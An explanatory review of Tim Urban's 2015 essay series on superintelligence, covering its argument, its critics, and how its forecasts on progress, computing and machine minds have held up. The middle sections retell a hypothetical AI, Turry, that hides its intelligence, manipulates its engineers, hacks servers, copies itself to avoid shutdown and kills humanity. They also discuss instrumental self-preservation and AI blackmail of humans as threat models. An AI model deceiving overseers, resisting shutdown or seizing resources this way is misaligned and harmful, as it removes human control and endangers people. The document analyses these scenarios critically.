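# Tim Urban's "The AI Revolution" (2015): its critics, and how its claims have held up

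## What the series claimed and how it was first received

"The AI Revolution" is a two-part illustrated essay on artificial intelligence by the American blogger Tim Urban. Urban writes and draws Wait But Why, a blog of very long explanatory posts that he founded with Andrew Finn in 2013. The first part, "The Road to Superintelligence", appeared on 22 January 2015, and the second, "Our Immortality or Extinction", followed the same month. Urban argues that machines far more intelligent than any person could exist within decades, and that their arrival would probably leave humanity either immortal or extinct.

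Urban wrote as a layman. By his own account, he had thought of AI as silly science fiction and had been highly sceptical that it could be dangerous. Futurist Gerd's *Must-read piece by Tim Urban (WaitButWhy): The AI Revolution* (2015) quotes the note that opened Part 1, in which Urban explained that the post had taken three weeks because he could not believe what he was reading. He recommended three books above the rest. He took his account of accelerating progress and most of his hopeful material from *The Singularity Is Near*, by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, and most of his material on the dangers from *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He thought James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* was the best general overview. His list of sources also includes many doubters, such as the psychologist Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the philosopher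 Hubert Dreyfus. Part 2 gives their views a few lines, but the structure of the argument comes from Kurzweil and Bostrom.

### The argument

Urban does not number his steps, but there are five.

1. Progress accelerates. In Part 1, which Gizmodo Australia reprinted in full, Urban imagines fetching a man from 1750 to see the world of 2015, where the shock of cars, phones and the internet might kill him. If that man wanted to shock somebody else as badly, a visitor from 1500 would not do. He would need someone from about 12,000 BC, before farming and cities, and that person in turn would have to go back more than 100,000 years. The intervals shrink, and Urban explains this by Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, the claim that technological progress speeds up because more advanced societies advance faster. Kurzweil reckoned that by 2000 the world was progressing at five times the average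 rate of the twentieth century, and that the twenty-first would bring a thousand times the progress of the twentieth. The growth need not be smooth. Each new technology follows an S-curve, meaning growth that starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off as the technology matures. Urban conceded that 2008 to 2015 had been a duller stretch than the years before it, and suggested that another spurt might be brewing.

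2. Narrow AI leads to artificial general intelligence. Narrow AI (Urban's "ANI") does one kind of task, like a spam filter or a chess program. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. Getting there takes computing power, and Urban borrowed Kurzweil's estimate that the brain performs about 10 quadrillion calculations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the day, China's Tianhe-2, already beat that figure, but it cost $390 million and drew 24 megawatts, against the brain's 20 watts. Kurzweil's preferred yardstick was what $1,000 would buy. By Urban's figures that came to a billionth of a brain in 1995, a millionth in 2005 and a thousandth in 2015, which put a whole brain's worth on course for 2025. AGI also needs the right software, and here Urban admitted that nobody knew how to write it. He described three routes. Engineers could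 copy the brain, either loosely, with artificial neural networks (webs of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken with feedback), or exactly, by scanning a real brain in thin slices and running the reconstruction on a computer. They could imitate evolution, breeding together the programs that do best on a set of tasks. Or they could build a computer whose job is AI research and let it rewrite itself, which Urban thought might be the most promising method.

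3. AGI soon becomes superintelligence. Superintelligence (Urban's "ASI") is Bostrom's term for an intellect much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. A machine at the human level would already have advantages over people. Its processors would run some ten million times faster than neurons fire, no skull would limit its size, and whatever one copy learned the others could have at once. The main reason Urban gives is recursive self-improvement: a system that works on its own intelligence gets better at that very work, so each gain makes the next one larger. The mathematician I. J. Good had named the result an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The passage from AGI to superintelligence is the takeoff, which Bostrom classes as fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. Urban's illustration is very fast indeed. A machine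 with a four-year-old's grasp of the world unifies the laws of physics within an hour, and 90 minutes later it is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human.

4. A superintelligence pursues whatever goal its makers gave it. Part 2 warns repeatedly against anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits or motives to something that is not human. Urban's example is the film robot that turns evil. He follows Bostrom in holding that intelligence and final goals are independent, so that a machine of any intelligence could have any goal, however trivial. To show the consequences he tells the story of Turry, a handwriting machine at a small company. Its programmed goal is to write and test as many notes as it can, as quickly as it can, and to keep improving. The engineers break a company rule and connect it to the internet for an hour. A month later toxic gas from microscopic robots kills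 every human being, and Turry goes on to cover the Earth in stacks of thank-you notes. No malice comes into it. People might have switched Turry off or altered its goal, and either would have meant fewer notes; their bodies were also a handy supply of atoms. Survival and resources are in this sense instrumental goals, stepping stones towards almost any final goal. Kinder-sounding instructions go wrong in Urban's telling too. A machine with orders to make people happy might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

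5. The outcome is therefore probably immortality or extinction. Urban pictures every species walking along a balance beam, from which 99.9% have so far fallen into extinction. Bostrom's suggestion is that the beam has another side, a state in which a species has become safe from extinction for good, and that only superintelligence could push humanity off in that direction. It might cure ageing, for instance, through the cell-repairing robots that Kurzweil expects in the human bloodstream. Or it might resemble Turry. The first superintelligence could also suppress any rival, so there might be only one attempt.

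Urban based his timeline on the Müller–Bostrom survey, a 2012–2013 poll of AI researchers and others, whose median respondent gave even odds of AGI by 2040. He added his own rough estimate of 20 years to get from AGI to superintelligence, which gave 2060. A 20-year transition is a slow takeoff in Bostrom's classification, and it fits poorly with the 90-minute scenario and the fate of Turry's engineers. Urban was open about much of the uncertainty. In Part 2, he says outright that no one can know what a superintelligence would do, and he presents the date as speculative. But in Part 1 he introduces the intelligence explosion by assuring readers that everything to come is "real science", so readers could come away with different impressions of how certain he was.

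The five steps also support different conclusions. Accelerating progress and cheap computing bear on when AGI arrives, but not on whether it would be dangerous. That depends on how machines acquire goals and how quickly they could become too capable for people to control. A reader can therefore reject Kurzweil's curves and still worry about the Turry scenario, or expect AGI soon and dismiss it.

### Readers and recommendations

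The series spread quickly. On 4 February 2015 the blogger Jason Kottke linked to both posts in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (2015), quoting at length the passage on the intelligence explosion, including its 90-minute scenario. Kottke raised no doubts about it, and wondered whether civilisations' own AI might stop them from lasting long enough for anyone to notice them. The technology news site Gizmodo Australia reprinted Part 1 with Urban's permission. In January 2018 the start-up investor Y Combinator (2018) introduced Urban on its podcast as a writer whose posts on AI, Elon Musk and the search for alien life had been read millions of times, though it gave no separate figure for the AI posts.

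People who worked on the risks of AI also liked the series. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to prevent powerful technologies from causing catastrophes, recommended it on 13 June 2015. In that recommendation, *Wait But Why* (2015), Guan called the series a "perfect primer for the layperson" and thorough enough for readers who already knew the subject. The institute was hardly neutral, since its concerns were largely the ones Urban was popularising, and he had mentioned in a footnote that Musk had just given it $10 million. Its praise is decent evidence that Urban represented those concerns fairly, but not much evidence that they were justified.

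BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, was still assigning Part 1 of Urban's *The AI Revolution* in April 2026, eleven years after it appeared. Part 1 was one of three main readings, with five more optional, in *Unit 2*, on the intelligence explosion, of the free course *AGI Strategy*. The course is intended partly for newcomers and carries the line "Most people start here". BlueDot had rearranged the unit by September 2026 and may no longer assign the essay. It has also recorded the essay (only Part 1) for a podcast of its core course readings.

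### Muehlhauser's reply

The most detailed early response came from Luke Muehlhauser, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make very advanced AI safe. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (20 May 2015), he guessed that Urban's posts were already among the most-read introductions to the topic since Kurzweil's book. He agreed with them in general and warmly thanked Urban for clearing up the evil-robot confusion, but he went through them quotation by quotation and disputed several statements about technology. He also pointed out that most AI systems of the time had no goals in Urban's sense and that almost nobody was working on recursive self-improvement, and he preferred a survey figure ten years later than Urban's. He called some of his objections nit-picky, and few of them affected Urban's conclusion. For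 example, he noted that Urban's claim that the world changed more between 1985 and 2015 than in the previous 30 years was heavily debated, but that most of the series did not depend on it.

Muehlhauser's final and main point concerned developers who, in Urban's account, give an early system a crude goal just to get it working and assume that they can revise the goal for safety later. He suspected that revision would come too late, because no choice of goals could make most early AGI designs robustly safe. In his analogy, a security expert named Bruce has three years to modify Microsoft Windows so that the best hackers on Earth cannot break into it. If he fails, the Earth is destroyed. Bruce replies that the task is impossible. Microsoft built Windows to be easy to use, flexible, affordable and compatible with a lot of other software, with just enough security to sell, and nobody can make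 it unhackable at the last minute. A system with a chance of resisting every attack needs different hardware and software from the ground up, which would take more than three years to build. Bruce succeeds only because other teams have spent decades on such a system, and he can add the features people need to theirs. MIRI hoped to be one of those other teams, and the reply ends by inviting gifted mathematicians and computer scientists to apply for a job there.

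If Muehlhauser was right, Urban had understated the problem, since a developer who took great care over the goal could still end up with an unsafe machine. But the comparison only works if a safe AGI is like an unhackable operating system, where a single flaw is enough to cause failure and something clever is looking for it. Ordinary software has many flaws, and people use it for years while its makers patch them. On 28 October 2017 Muehlhauser edited the passage to hedge his claim and added a footnote calling the view contentious. He described the researcher Paul Christiano as relatively optimistic about making advanced AI safe and Eliezer Yudkowsky as very pessimistic. He wrote that he still leaned towards pessimism but gave substantial weight to people who had worked on the problem longer and were often more hopeful.

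Commenters on the reply were mildly split. Rob Miles wrote that Urban's series was much more accurate than almost anything else for the same audience, and hoped that a revised version would include the corrections. Lyle Cantor was "not entirely satisfied" with how Urban had handled the risk, and linked to another introduction that he had written himself.

Harsher criticism came from elsewhere, and much of it addressed Kurzweil, Bostrom or the general idea of superintelligence without mentioning Urban. One charge is that the argument wrongly treats past growth in technology as good evidence that machines will soon match and then pass human intelligence. Another is that it wrongly assumes a very capable AI would chase one fixed goal without limit and could improve itself almost overnight. A third is that it presents experts as expecting superintelligence by about 2060, and humanity's fate to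 be decided soon after, when they are in fact divided and uncertain.

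## The charge that it extrapolates curves

Urban imagines a man from 1750 who is brought to 2015 and might die of shock. He uses this idea to define a Die Progress Unit, or DPU, as the number of years it takes the world to change so much that the shock would kill a visitor from the start of the period. Each DPU has been shorter than the last. In Gizmodo Australia's reprint of Part 1, Urban adds that if Kurzweil is right, the next one might take only a couple of decades, so 2030 could stun us as 2015 would stun the man from 1750.

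Urban finds the same pattern on a smaller scale in *Back to the Future*. The film came out in 1985 and sends a teenager to 1955, where the price of soda and the newness of television confuse him. A remake that sent a teenager from 2015 back to 1985 would have far more to play with, Urban argues, because 1985 was a time before personal computers, the internet or mobile phones. (It wasn't quite. Shops had been selling personal computers since the late 1970s.)

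The numbers come from Kurzweil, who believes that the world made as much progress between 2000 and 2014 as in the whole twentieth century, that it would do so again by 2021, and that a couple of decades later it would do so several times in a single year. His claim that the twenty-first century will bring 1,000 times the progress of the twentieth roughly follows if the rate of progress doubles every ten years. Ten doublings make 2^10, or 1,024, so each year would see 1,024 times the progress of the same year a century before. His dates fit that rate only loosely, since a strict ten-year doubling would have completed the first repeat in 2010 and the second around 2016.

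Urban describes S-curves, in which growth eventually levels off, but he follows Kurzweil in treating them as parts of a larger exponential trend that continues because a new technology takes over as each one matures. Pointing out that S-curves exist is therefore not enough to answer him. A critic has to show either that the larger trend is an illusion or that it cannot be relied on to continue.

### Progress in what?

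Some readers questioned the vertical axis of Urban's graph of human progress. In a Boing Boing forum thread titled *"The Road to Superintelligence," meaty long-read on future of artificial intelligence*, one commenter asked what units the graph used, and another joked that the standard unit was the kiloadvance. The lack of a unit is a serious problem for the forecast that a twentieth century's worth of progress would take place between 2014 and 2021. Nobody can prove that forecast wrong, because nobody knows what would count as that much progress.

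The DPU is a loose measure because it depends on what the traveller looks at. Someone who travelled from January 2015 to December 2026 might be badly shaken by a conversation with a computer but find kitchens, car parks and airports little changed.

The science writer Adam Becker raises a deeper objection in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). He is criticising Kurzweil and never mentions Urban, but the same objection can be made to the DPU. People know the recent past in more detail than the distant past, so any list of milestones will cluster near the present, whatever the actual pace of change. Becker thinks Kurzweil has mistaken this effect for acceleration. He points out that Kurzweil's list omits gunpowder, Newtonian physics, the railway and the germ theory of disease, none of which fits the trend. Kurzweil found the same pattern in milestones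 from fifteen other sources, but that is weak support if their compilers shared the same view of history.

Becker's objection is stronger against the smooth curve than against acceleration itself. Stone tools did change very slowly, and poor memory can hardly explain the difference between 10,000 years of the Palaeolithic and the past two centuries. But even real acceleration can be a bad guide to the future. Becker recalls that in 1960 researchers at the University of Illinois found that the human population had been growing faster than exponentially for two thousand years. They jokingly extended the curve, which reached infinity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Population growth peaked at 2.2% a year in 1963 and had fallen to 0.9% by 2023.

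Writers also disagree about whether progress was still speeding up when Urban wrote. Muehlhauser, replying to Urban directly, thought the claim might hold for information technology but fail for energy and transport. He pointed to Tyler Cowen, Peter Thiel, Robert Gordon and Jonathan Huebner, who argue that innovation in general has slowed, and to other writers who dispute some of their arguments. A visitor from 1955 would recognise the cars, refrigerators and jet airliners of 2015. Computing did improve extremely fast, but Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, gives a reason not to expect the same rate elsewhere. Each doubling of computing power helps researchers find drugs or evaluate treatments, but it improves health less than one might hope, so health improves at a rate more like that of a savings account than a microchip.

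### Harder ideas and flattening curves

The Law of Accelerating Returns rests on the idea that better tools make it easier to build the next tools. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves described an opposing mechanism, the "complexity brake", in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay about Kurzweil and the novelist Vernor Vinge that predates Urban's series. They argued that the further scientists get into a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need for each further step. In the extract that appears in *Existential risk from AI*, they conclude that Kurzweil's timetable would need a massive acceleration in brain science, which they did not expect.

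The best evidence for such a brake comes from Kurzweil's favourite example, Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Becker cites economists at Stanford and MIT who found that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. They also estimated that, across the American economy, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. This growth is exponential, but it took exponentially growing effort and did not sustain itself in the way Kurzweil's law requires.

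Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a student page on Kurzweil, summarises the work of the physicist Theodore Modis, who collected real cases in which growth that at first looked exponential turned out to be the lower half of an S-curve, which levels off. TechTalks' *Is it time to retire futurism?* (2022) objects on mathematical grounds to Kurzweil's claim that the world is near the "knee" of the curve, where events begin to erupt. An exponential has no knee, because every stretch of it looks the same when the axis is rescaled. A graph that seems to turn upwards at the present does so because of its scale.

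Kurzweil's defence is that each technology follows an S-curve, but a new one takes over and the total keeps rising. In computing, electromechanical machines gave way to vacuum tubes, then to single transistors, then to integrated circuits. One reader in the Boing Boing thread argued likewise that when silicon reaches its limits, computing can move to molecular or 3D designs. Another replied that there was no evidence for this and that many promising successors had come to nothing. Becker agrees with the second reader. In 2005 Kurzweil expected carbon nanotubes to replace silicon at about this time, and they have not. Becker also points to human speed records, which climbed from horses through trains and aircraft to rockets until Apollo 10 returned from the Moon in May 1969. That record still stood when he wrote, because no new kind of vehicle had succeeded the rocket.

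The most effective reply to this charge is *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which Scott Alexander published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. It is about AI but does not name Urban. Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but asks how anyone knows when. United Nations demographers kept forecasting that falling birth rates would level out, but the rates kept falling. Energy forecasters made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. In early 2026 a team at the Wharton business school fitted a flattening curve to a measure of AI progress, and the next model released exceeded it. Alexander suggests that someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI to 2019, seven years earlier, so on his assumption the chance that it ends within two years is 2/(7+2), or 22%.

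This is a good defence of a short, measured trend, but it gives much less support to Urban's curve, which runs from the Stone Age to 2050 and has no measurements on it. Alexander also says that anyone who understands the process behind a trend should use that knowledge first. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tries to do this for METR's time horizon, the measure that the Wharton team used. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete. It has grown exponentially since 2019, and so has the computing power that developers use. The paper's model treats the two as proportional, so slower growth in computing power would also slow growth in the time horizon. Critics can dispute this model, and evidence from the next few years can refute it.

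### A brain for $1,000

Urban does give units and a date for one forecast in Part 1. He predicts that by 2025, $1,000 will buy a brain's worth of computing, or 10^16 calculations per second, up from 10^13 in 2015.

Urban's own premises do not quite support his date for parity with the human brain. He explains the growth in computing power by Moore's law, with a doubling every two years. That rate gives five doublings in a decade, a factor of 32, and would put parity in 2035. The series he quotes shows a thousandfold gain per decade, which requires a doubling every year.

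Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080 graphics card went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $999. Nvidia rates it at about 56 trillion operations per second at standard precision, where each number uses 32 bits, and about 1,800 trillion at 4 bits, where each number can have only sixteen values.

| $1,000 of computing in 2025 | Operations per second | Shortfall against 10^16 |
|---|---|---|
| Urban's expectation | 10^16 | none |
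| Two-year doubling from Urban's 2015 figure | 3.2 × 10^14 | 31-fold |
| RTX 5080, 32-bit | 5.6 × 10^13 | about 180-fold |
| RTX 5080, 4-bit | 1.8 × 10^15 | about 6-fold |

At standard precision the forecast failed badly. The gain over the decade from Urban's starting point was less than sixfold, well below even Moore's law. The 4-bit result is much closer, and it is a legitimate measure because many neural networks run well at such low precision. But Nvidia's figure assumes that the card can skip half of the multiplications, and without that assumption the shortfall is about 11-fold. Becker estimates that personal computers perform around a trillion operations per second, 10,000 times fewer than forecast, but his figure describes an ordinary processor and excludes graphics cards.

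The computing power needed to match the brain is less certain than any of these figures. Kurzweil's range for matching what the brain does starts at 10^14, which the card nearly reaches at 32 bits and easily passes at 4 bits. His upper bound for simulating a brain in detail is 10^19, and Becker cites a 2008 study, co-written by Bostrom, suggesting that the true figure could be ten million times higher. The lowest and highest estimates are therefore twelve orders of magnitude apart. Even with a thousandfold improvement per decade, it would take 40 years to cross that range.

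Muehlhauser objected that matching the brain's computing power might not matter. A machine need not work like a brain, any more than an aeroplane works like a bird, so general intelligence might take much less computing power than a brain has. More power lets designers succeed with a less efficient design.

### Worms, brains and nanobots

Urban's other technological forecasts came out worse. To show that copying a brain was feasible, he wrote that scientists had just emulated the brain of a one-millimetre worm with 302 neurons. Muehlhauser's entire comment was "No we haven't." The sentence in Gizmodo Australia's reprint contains both "not yet" and "just recently", which looks like a correction that lost its strikethrough. Biologists had published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, but they could not work out from the diagram alone how the living network behaves. Urban expected an ant brain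 to be emulated before too long, and then a mouse brain, but nobody has done either.

Urban also reported optimistic estimates that scientists could reverse-engineer the human brain by 2030. Muehlhauser suspected that "approximately zero neuroscientists" believed this. The deadline is still some years off, but the progress it required has not happened. Kurzweil had expected the resolution of non-invasive brain scans to double about every year. According to Becker, the best scans of living people in 2024 were not noticeably sharper than those of 2000, and no scanner could pick out individual synapses, the connections between neurons.

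Urban gave Kurzweil's date, the 2020s, for advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that build almost anything atom by atom, as the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed in the 1980s. Muehlhauser thought that almost no nanotechnologists would agree, and noticed that Urban's footnote cited a page of Kurzweil's book that was about something else. Chemists have since built working molecular machines, but of a different sort. Fraser Stoddart, who shared a Nobel Prize for them, told Becker that shrinking cars and bicycles to molecular size "just makes no sense", because matter behaves so differently at that scale. With three years of the decade left, no machine of the kind Drexler proposed seems close.

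Urban vouched for Kurzweil by citing a record of 86% correct predictions. Muehlhauser pointed out that Kurzweil had graded himself and that independent graders scored him much lower. Muehlhauser still guessed that the record was impressive, since hardly anyone else had made so many specific, checkable forecasts. Defenders of the curve sometimes overstate how accurate such forecasts have been. A contest entry that links to Urban's essay is titled *The people who predicted exponential/escalating advancement in AI were always right*, but I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion likely by 1978, and none occurred.

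### What drove AI instead

AI nevertheless advanced faster after 2015 than many of the sceptics expected. In 2024 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Becker quotes, compared large language models (neural networks trained on vast amounts of text) to earlier bouts of hype and warned that another "AI winter" might come soon. Two years later the models are much more capable. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the research group's combined index of benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, about when developers started training models to reason at length. The shape of the curve still depends on the unit of measurement. The same models follow a nearly straight line on Epoch's index and a steep exponential on METR's time horizon, though both measures show an acceleration.

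This progress came from deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers, rather than from the $1,000 computer. Urban called it "spectacularly difficult" to build a computer that could tell a dog from a cat. But in a contest that the data-science site Kaggle had closed in February 2014, eleven months before Part 1 appeared, the winning program used a deep neural network to sort photographs of cats and dogs with almost 99% accuracy. Urban was right that perception had defeated programmers for decades, but this example had recently stopped being difficult.

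Urban included neural networks among his routes to AGI, as a way of copying the brain. Muehlhauser doubted that they were a good example of the insight AGI would need, since they dated back to the 1940s and resembled the brain "only in the most basic sense". He preferred temporal-difference learning, a method of learning from predicted rewards that computer scientists used before anyone found it in the brain. He was right about the resemblance, and Becker says much the same of today's networks. But Urban's choice was a better guide to where progress would come from, because every leading AI system is now a neural network. Muehlhauser's example was also reasonable, since temporal-difference learning is a form of reinforcement learning, which has been central to the recent reasoning models. Neither example supports Urban's expectation that studying the brain would keep yielding the important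 tricks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives most weight to the switch in 2017–2018 to the Transformer, a network design that came out of engineering work on language and whose advantage grows with scale.

The other large factor was money. The $999 card, running at full speed and standard precision, would take about 57,000 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Developers do it in months by filling data centres with much more expensive chips. Kurzweil's measure was what one person can afford, so it left out the growth that mattered most, which was in how much companies were willing to spend.

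Better algorithms also reduced the computation needed for a given capability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate of a threefold reduction a year for 2012 to 2023 and arrives at 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. The estimates differ partly because the older one leaves out improvements made after the main training run. Urban allowed for such gains in general terms, writing that a single insight into software could change the pace overnight, but his dated forecast was about hardware.

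### Computers that do AI research

Urban favoured the self-improving computer as a route to AGI and said that most current models of reaching it involved self-improvement. Muehlhauser replied, "They do? Says who?" He expected human engineers to do most of the work until shortly before AGI, and self-improvement to matter mainly afterwards.

Muehlhauser was right for the first decade, when people designed the networks, gathered the data and paid for the chips. That has begun to change. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported in September that OpenAI was using AI to speed up its own research. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that faster progress was creating new dangers. He called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

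This is closer to what Urban had in mind than almost anything people were doing in 2015, but he imagined a program rewriting itself, whereas here a company is using programs to speed up its research. Faster work on some tasks also doesn't speed up a laboratory in proportion, because somebody still has to choose the experiments and wait for the results. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considers whether a jump in Anthropic's models in 2026 came from AI making its researchers three times as productive. He doubts it, and one of the other explanations he considers is an unusually large increase in training compute.

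Research by machines does weaken one argument against Kurzweil. Becker says that growth has survived the rising difficulty of new ideas only because the number of researchers kept multiplying, and that this cannot last. That limit is much less obvious if software can do the research, since a laboratory can copy a program far faster than a country can train scientists. Whether growth can last then depends on whether ideas or experiments are scarcer. Whitfill and colleagues assume that better algorithms depend on investment in compute, and in their model software self-improvement alone cannot produce runaway growth. If they are right, a laboratory with any number of automated researchers would still need more chips to keep up the pace.

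## The charge that it misdescribes machine minds

Curves may help predict when very capable machines will arrive, but they cannot show how those machines would behave. Urban relies instead on the story of Turry, a handwriting machine that kills everyone so it can keep writing notes.

The crucial part of the story, in Part 2 on Wait But Why, happens without the engineers' knowledge. Turry becomes far more intelligent than humans and hides this. When the engineers ask what would help, it requests samples of casual English, having worked out that they will persuade themselves to connect it to the internet. During its hour online, it hacks into servers, tricks hundreds of people into running errands, has DNA delivered to laboratories that will unknowingly help build nanobots, and stores copies of its code in case somebody switches it off. The engineers then disconnect it, suspecting nothing.

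For this to work as a forecast, six things must be roughly true. Intelligence must lie on one scale, so that a machine can climb from handwriting to world conquest. The climb must be fast enough that nobody reacts. The machine's motive must be whatever its makers programmed, and a highly intelligent machine must be able to keep a trivial goal. Most goals must give a machine reasons to keep running and gather resources. Finally, a machine without specially coded values must be amoral, so that nothing restrains it. Most of the critics who attacked these premises were writing about Bostrom, though Muehlhauser was responding to Urban.

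### One scale of intelligence

Urban draws intelligence as a staircase with a step for each kind of animal. A machine two steps above us would have thoughts we could never follow, even if it tried to explain them, and the machine at the end of his intelligence explosion stands far above the top of the drawing. In a footnote he concedes that he placed the animals by rough guess, with no numerical data. (He also says he is proud of the drawings.)

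The Gizmodo reprint of Part 1 has the same problem when it describes a machine becoming "170,000 times more intelligent than a human", because Urban gives no unit. The IQ of 12,952 he mentions shortly afterwards doesn't supply one, because IQ scores compare people with other people. On the usual scale, that score would be about 857 standard deviations above the average, which no test could produce.

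In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a Technium essay aimed at Bostrom, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objects to the idea that intelligence is a ladder. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla. He argues that nobody can, because thinking consists of many abilities that vary separately. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it left several thousand acorns. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless and that engineers will always have to trade one ability against another. No single machine outdoes an average person at every physical task, and he expects the same to be true of mental tasks.

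The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a similar complaint in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk about Bostrom's book that he published on his site Idle Words. He thought believers treated intelligence like processor speed, when nobody knew whether it was a quantity that could keep rising. He also doubted that intelligence brought much power. He gave the examples of Stephen Hawking, who could not have talked a cat into a cat carrier, and the Australian army, which failed to defeat the emus with machine guns in the 1930s.

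In *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, written for MIRI, Matthew Graves admits that the terms are vague but denies that the argument depends on them. He argues that some abilities must be very general, because people can build submarines, particle accelerators and medicines without having evolved a separate brain module for each. He adds that a program with an internet connection could hire somebody to put the cat in the carrier, and that humans are easier than cats to persuade, pay or blackmail.

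Graves's reply preserves most of the argument that AI could be dangerous. A machine that surpassed people at science, planning, persuasion and hacking would be formidable whether or not anyone could combine those abilities into one number, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only superiority in practically every field. CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* likewise found Kevin Kelly's case against superhuman AI unconvincing. Urban's staircase is harder to defend. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless there is a single quantity to measure. Anyone can invent one by choosing and weighting tasks, but an equally reasonable choice could give a very different answer. Their argument develops a critique by the philosopher Susan Schneider, whose essay "Alien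 Minds" is among Urban's sources.

The AI systems of 2026 fit the critics' picture better than Urban's. They have contributed to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and reached gold-medal standard at the world finals of a leading programming contest. They also get simple things wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged about 86% when they had to answer all four variants of a question correctly. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. The researchers deliberately looked for questions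 that would make a failure surprising, so the test is better evidence that odd weaknesses exist than of how common they are.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar pattern in 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that call for visual intuition. Misperceiving the picture caused 53% of the failures, while faulty abstract reasoning caused only 5%.

Office work is another weak point. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people. The shortfall may not last, since *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had put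 the two leading models of the day at 65% each in October.

Even a comparison between two machines depends on what is measured. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index by 166 to 164 but lost to it on software engineering by 164 to 167. However, scores on different tests tend to rise together, and an overall index would be of little use if they did not. These models seem to have something like general ability, though they can still have many strange gaps in what they can do.

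Urban had already described the gaps in Part 1, where he explains that calculus is easy for a computer and vision is extremely hard. He quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's observation that AI could do most things that need thinking but few that people do "without thinking". He also shows a photograph of a black rock, which a computer of the time would have taken for a flat collage of greys. This account needs at least two dimensions and predicts the results of 2026 rather well, but the staircase in Part 2 leaves it out.

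Sceptics can misuse these failures too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even very capable AI to fail at things that look obvious to us, just as humans would fail at things that look obvious to a dolphin. A miscounted mug is therefore poor evidence that a system lacks general intelligence.

### Hours, months or decades

In Urban's fastest scenario, a machine goes from a four-year-old's understanding to superintelligence in an afternoon. He supports this by claiming that human intelligence spans a narrower range than we think. On a scale that includes mice and chimps, the village idiot and Einstein are close together, so a machine that was improving quickly would pass from one to the other almost at once.

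Scott Alexander illustrated Yudkowsky's version of this argument with hypothetical dates in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). An AI that reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimp in 2030 might match an average man on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. Alexander had once found this argument very convincing, and the sudden success of Go programs seemed to confirm it. But he reported that the researcher Katja Grace had looked at other cases and found that chess programs took roughly fifty years to get from beating the weakest human players to beating the best.

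Muehlhauser raised a different objection to the 90 minutes, which is that a mind learns a great deal by interacting with the world and sometimes has to wait for a slow natural process to finish. For a machine that thinks as fast as Urban's, even a one-second experiment is slow. Kevin Kelly calls the belief that thinking alone is enough "thinkism". He argues that nobody, however intelligent, could discover how cells age by reading the existing literature and thinking hard about it, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Turry's nanobots illustrate the problem, since the machine develops a technology that no one has ever built, in secret and within a month, apparently without a single failed prototype.

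Graves has a partial answer, though he was replying to Cegłowski's point that children need years of contact with the world. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years will have seen 100,000. Britain's National Health Service sees that many in 3.6 hours, so a machine that learned from all its records for one year would gain about 50,000 years of medical experience. The argument applies to any experience that can accumulate in many places at once. Learning this way doesn't shorten a trial in which patients have to take a drug for five years, although a better scientist might need fewer trials.

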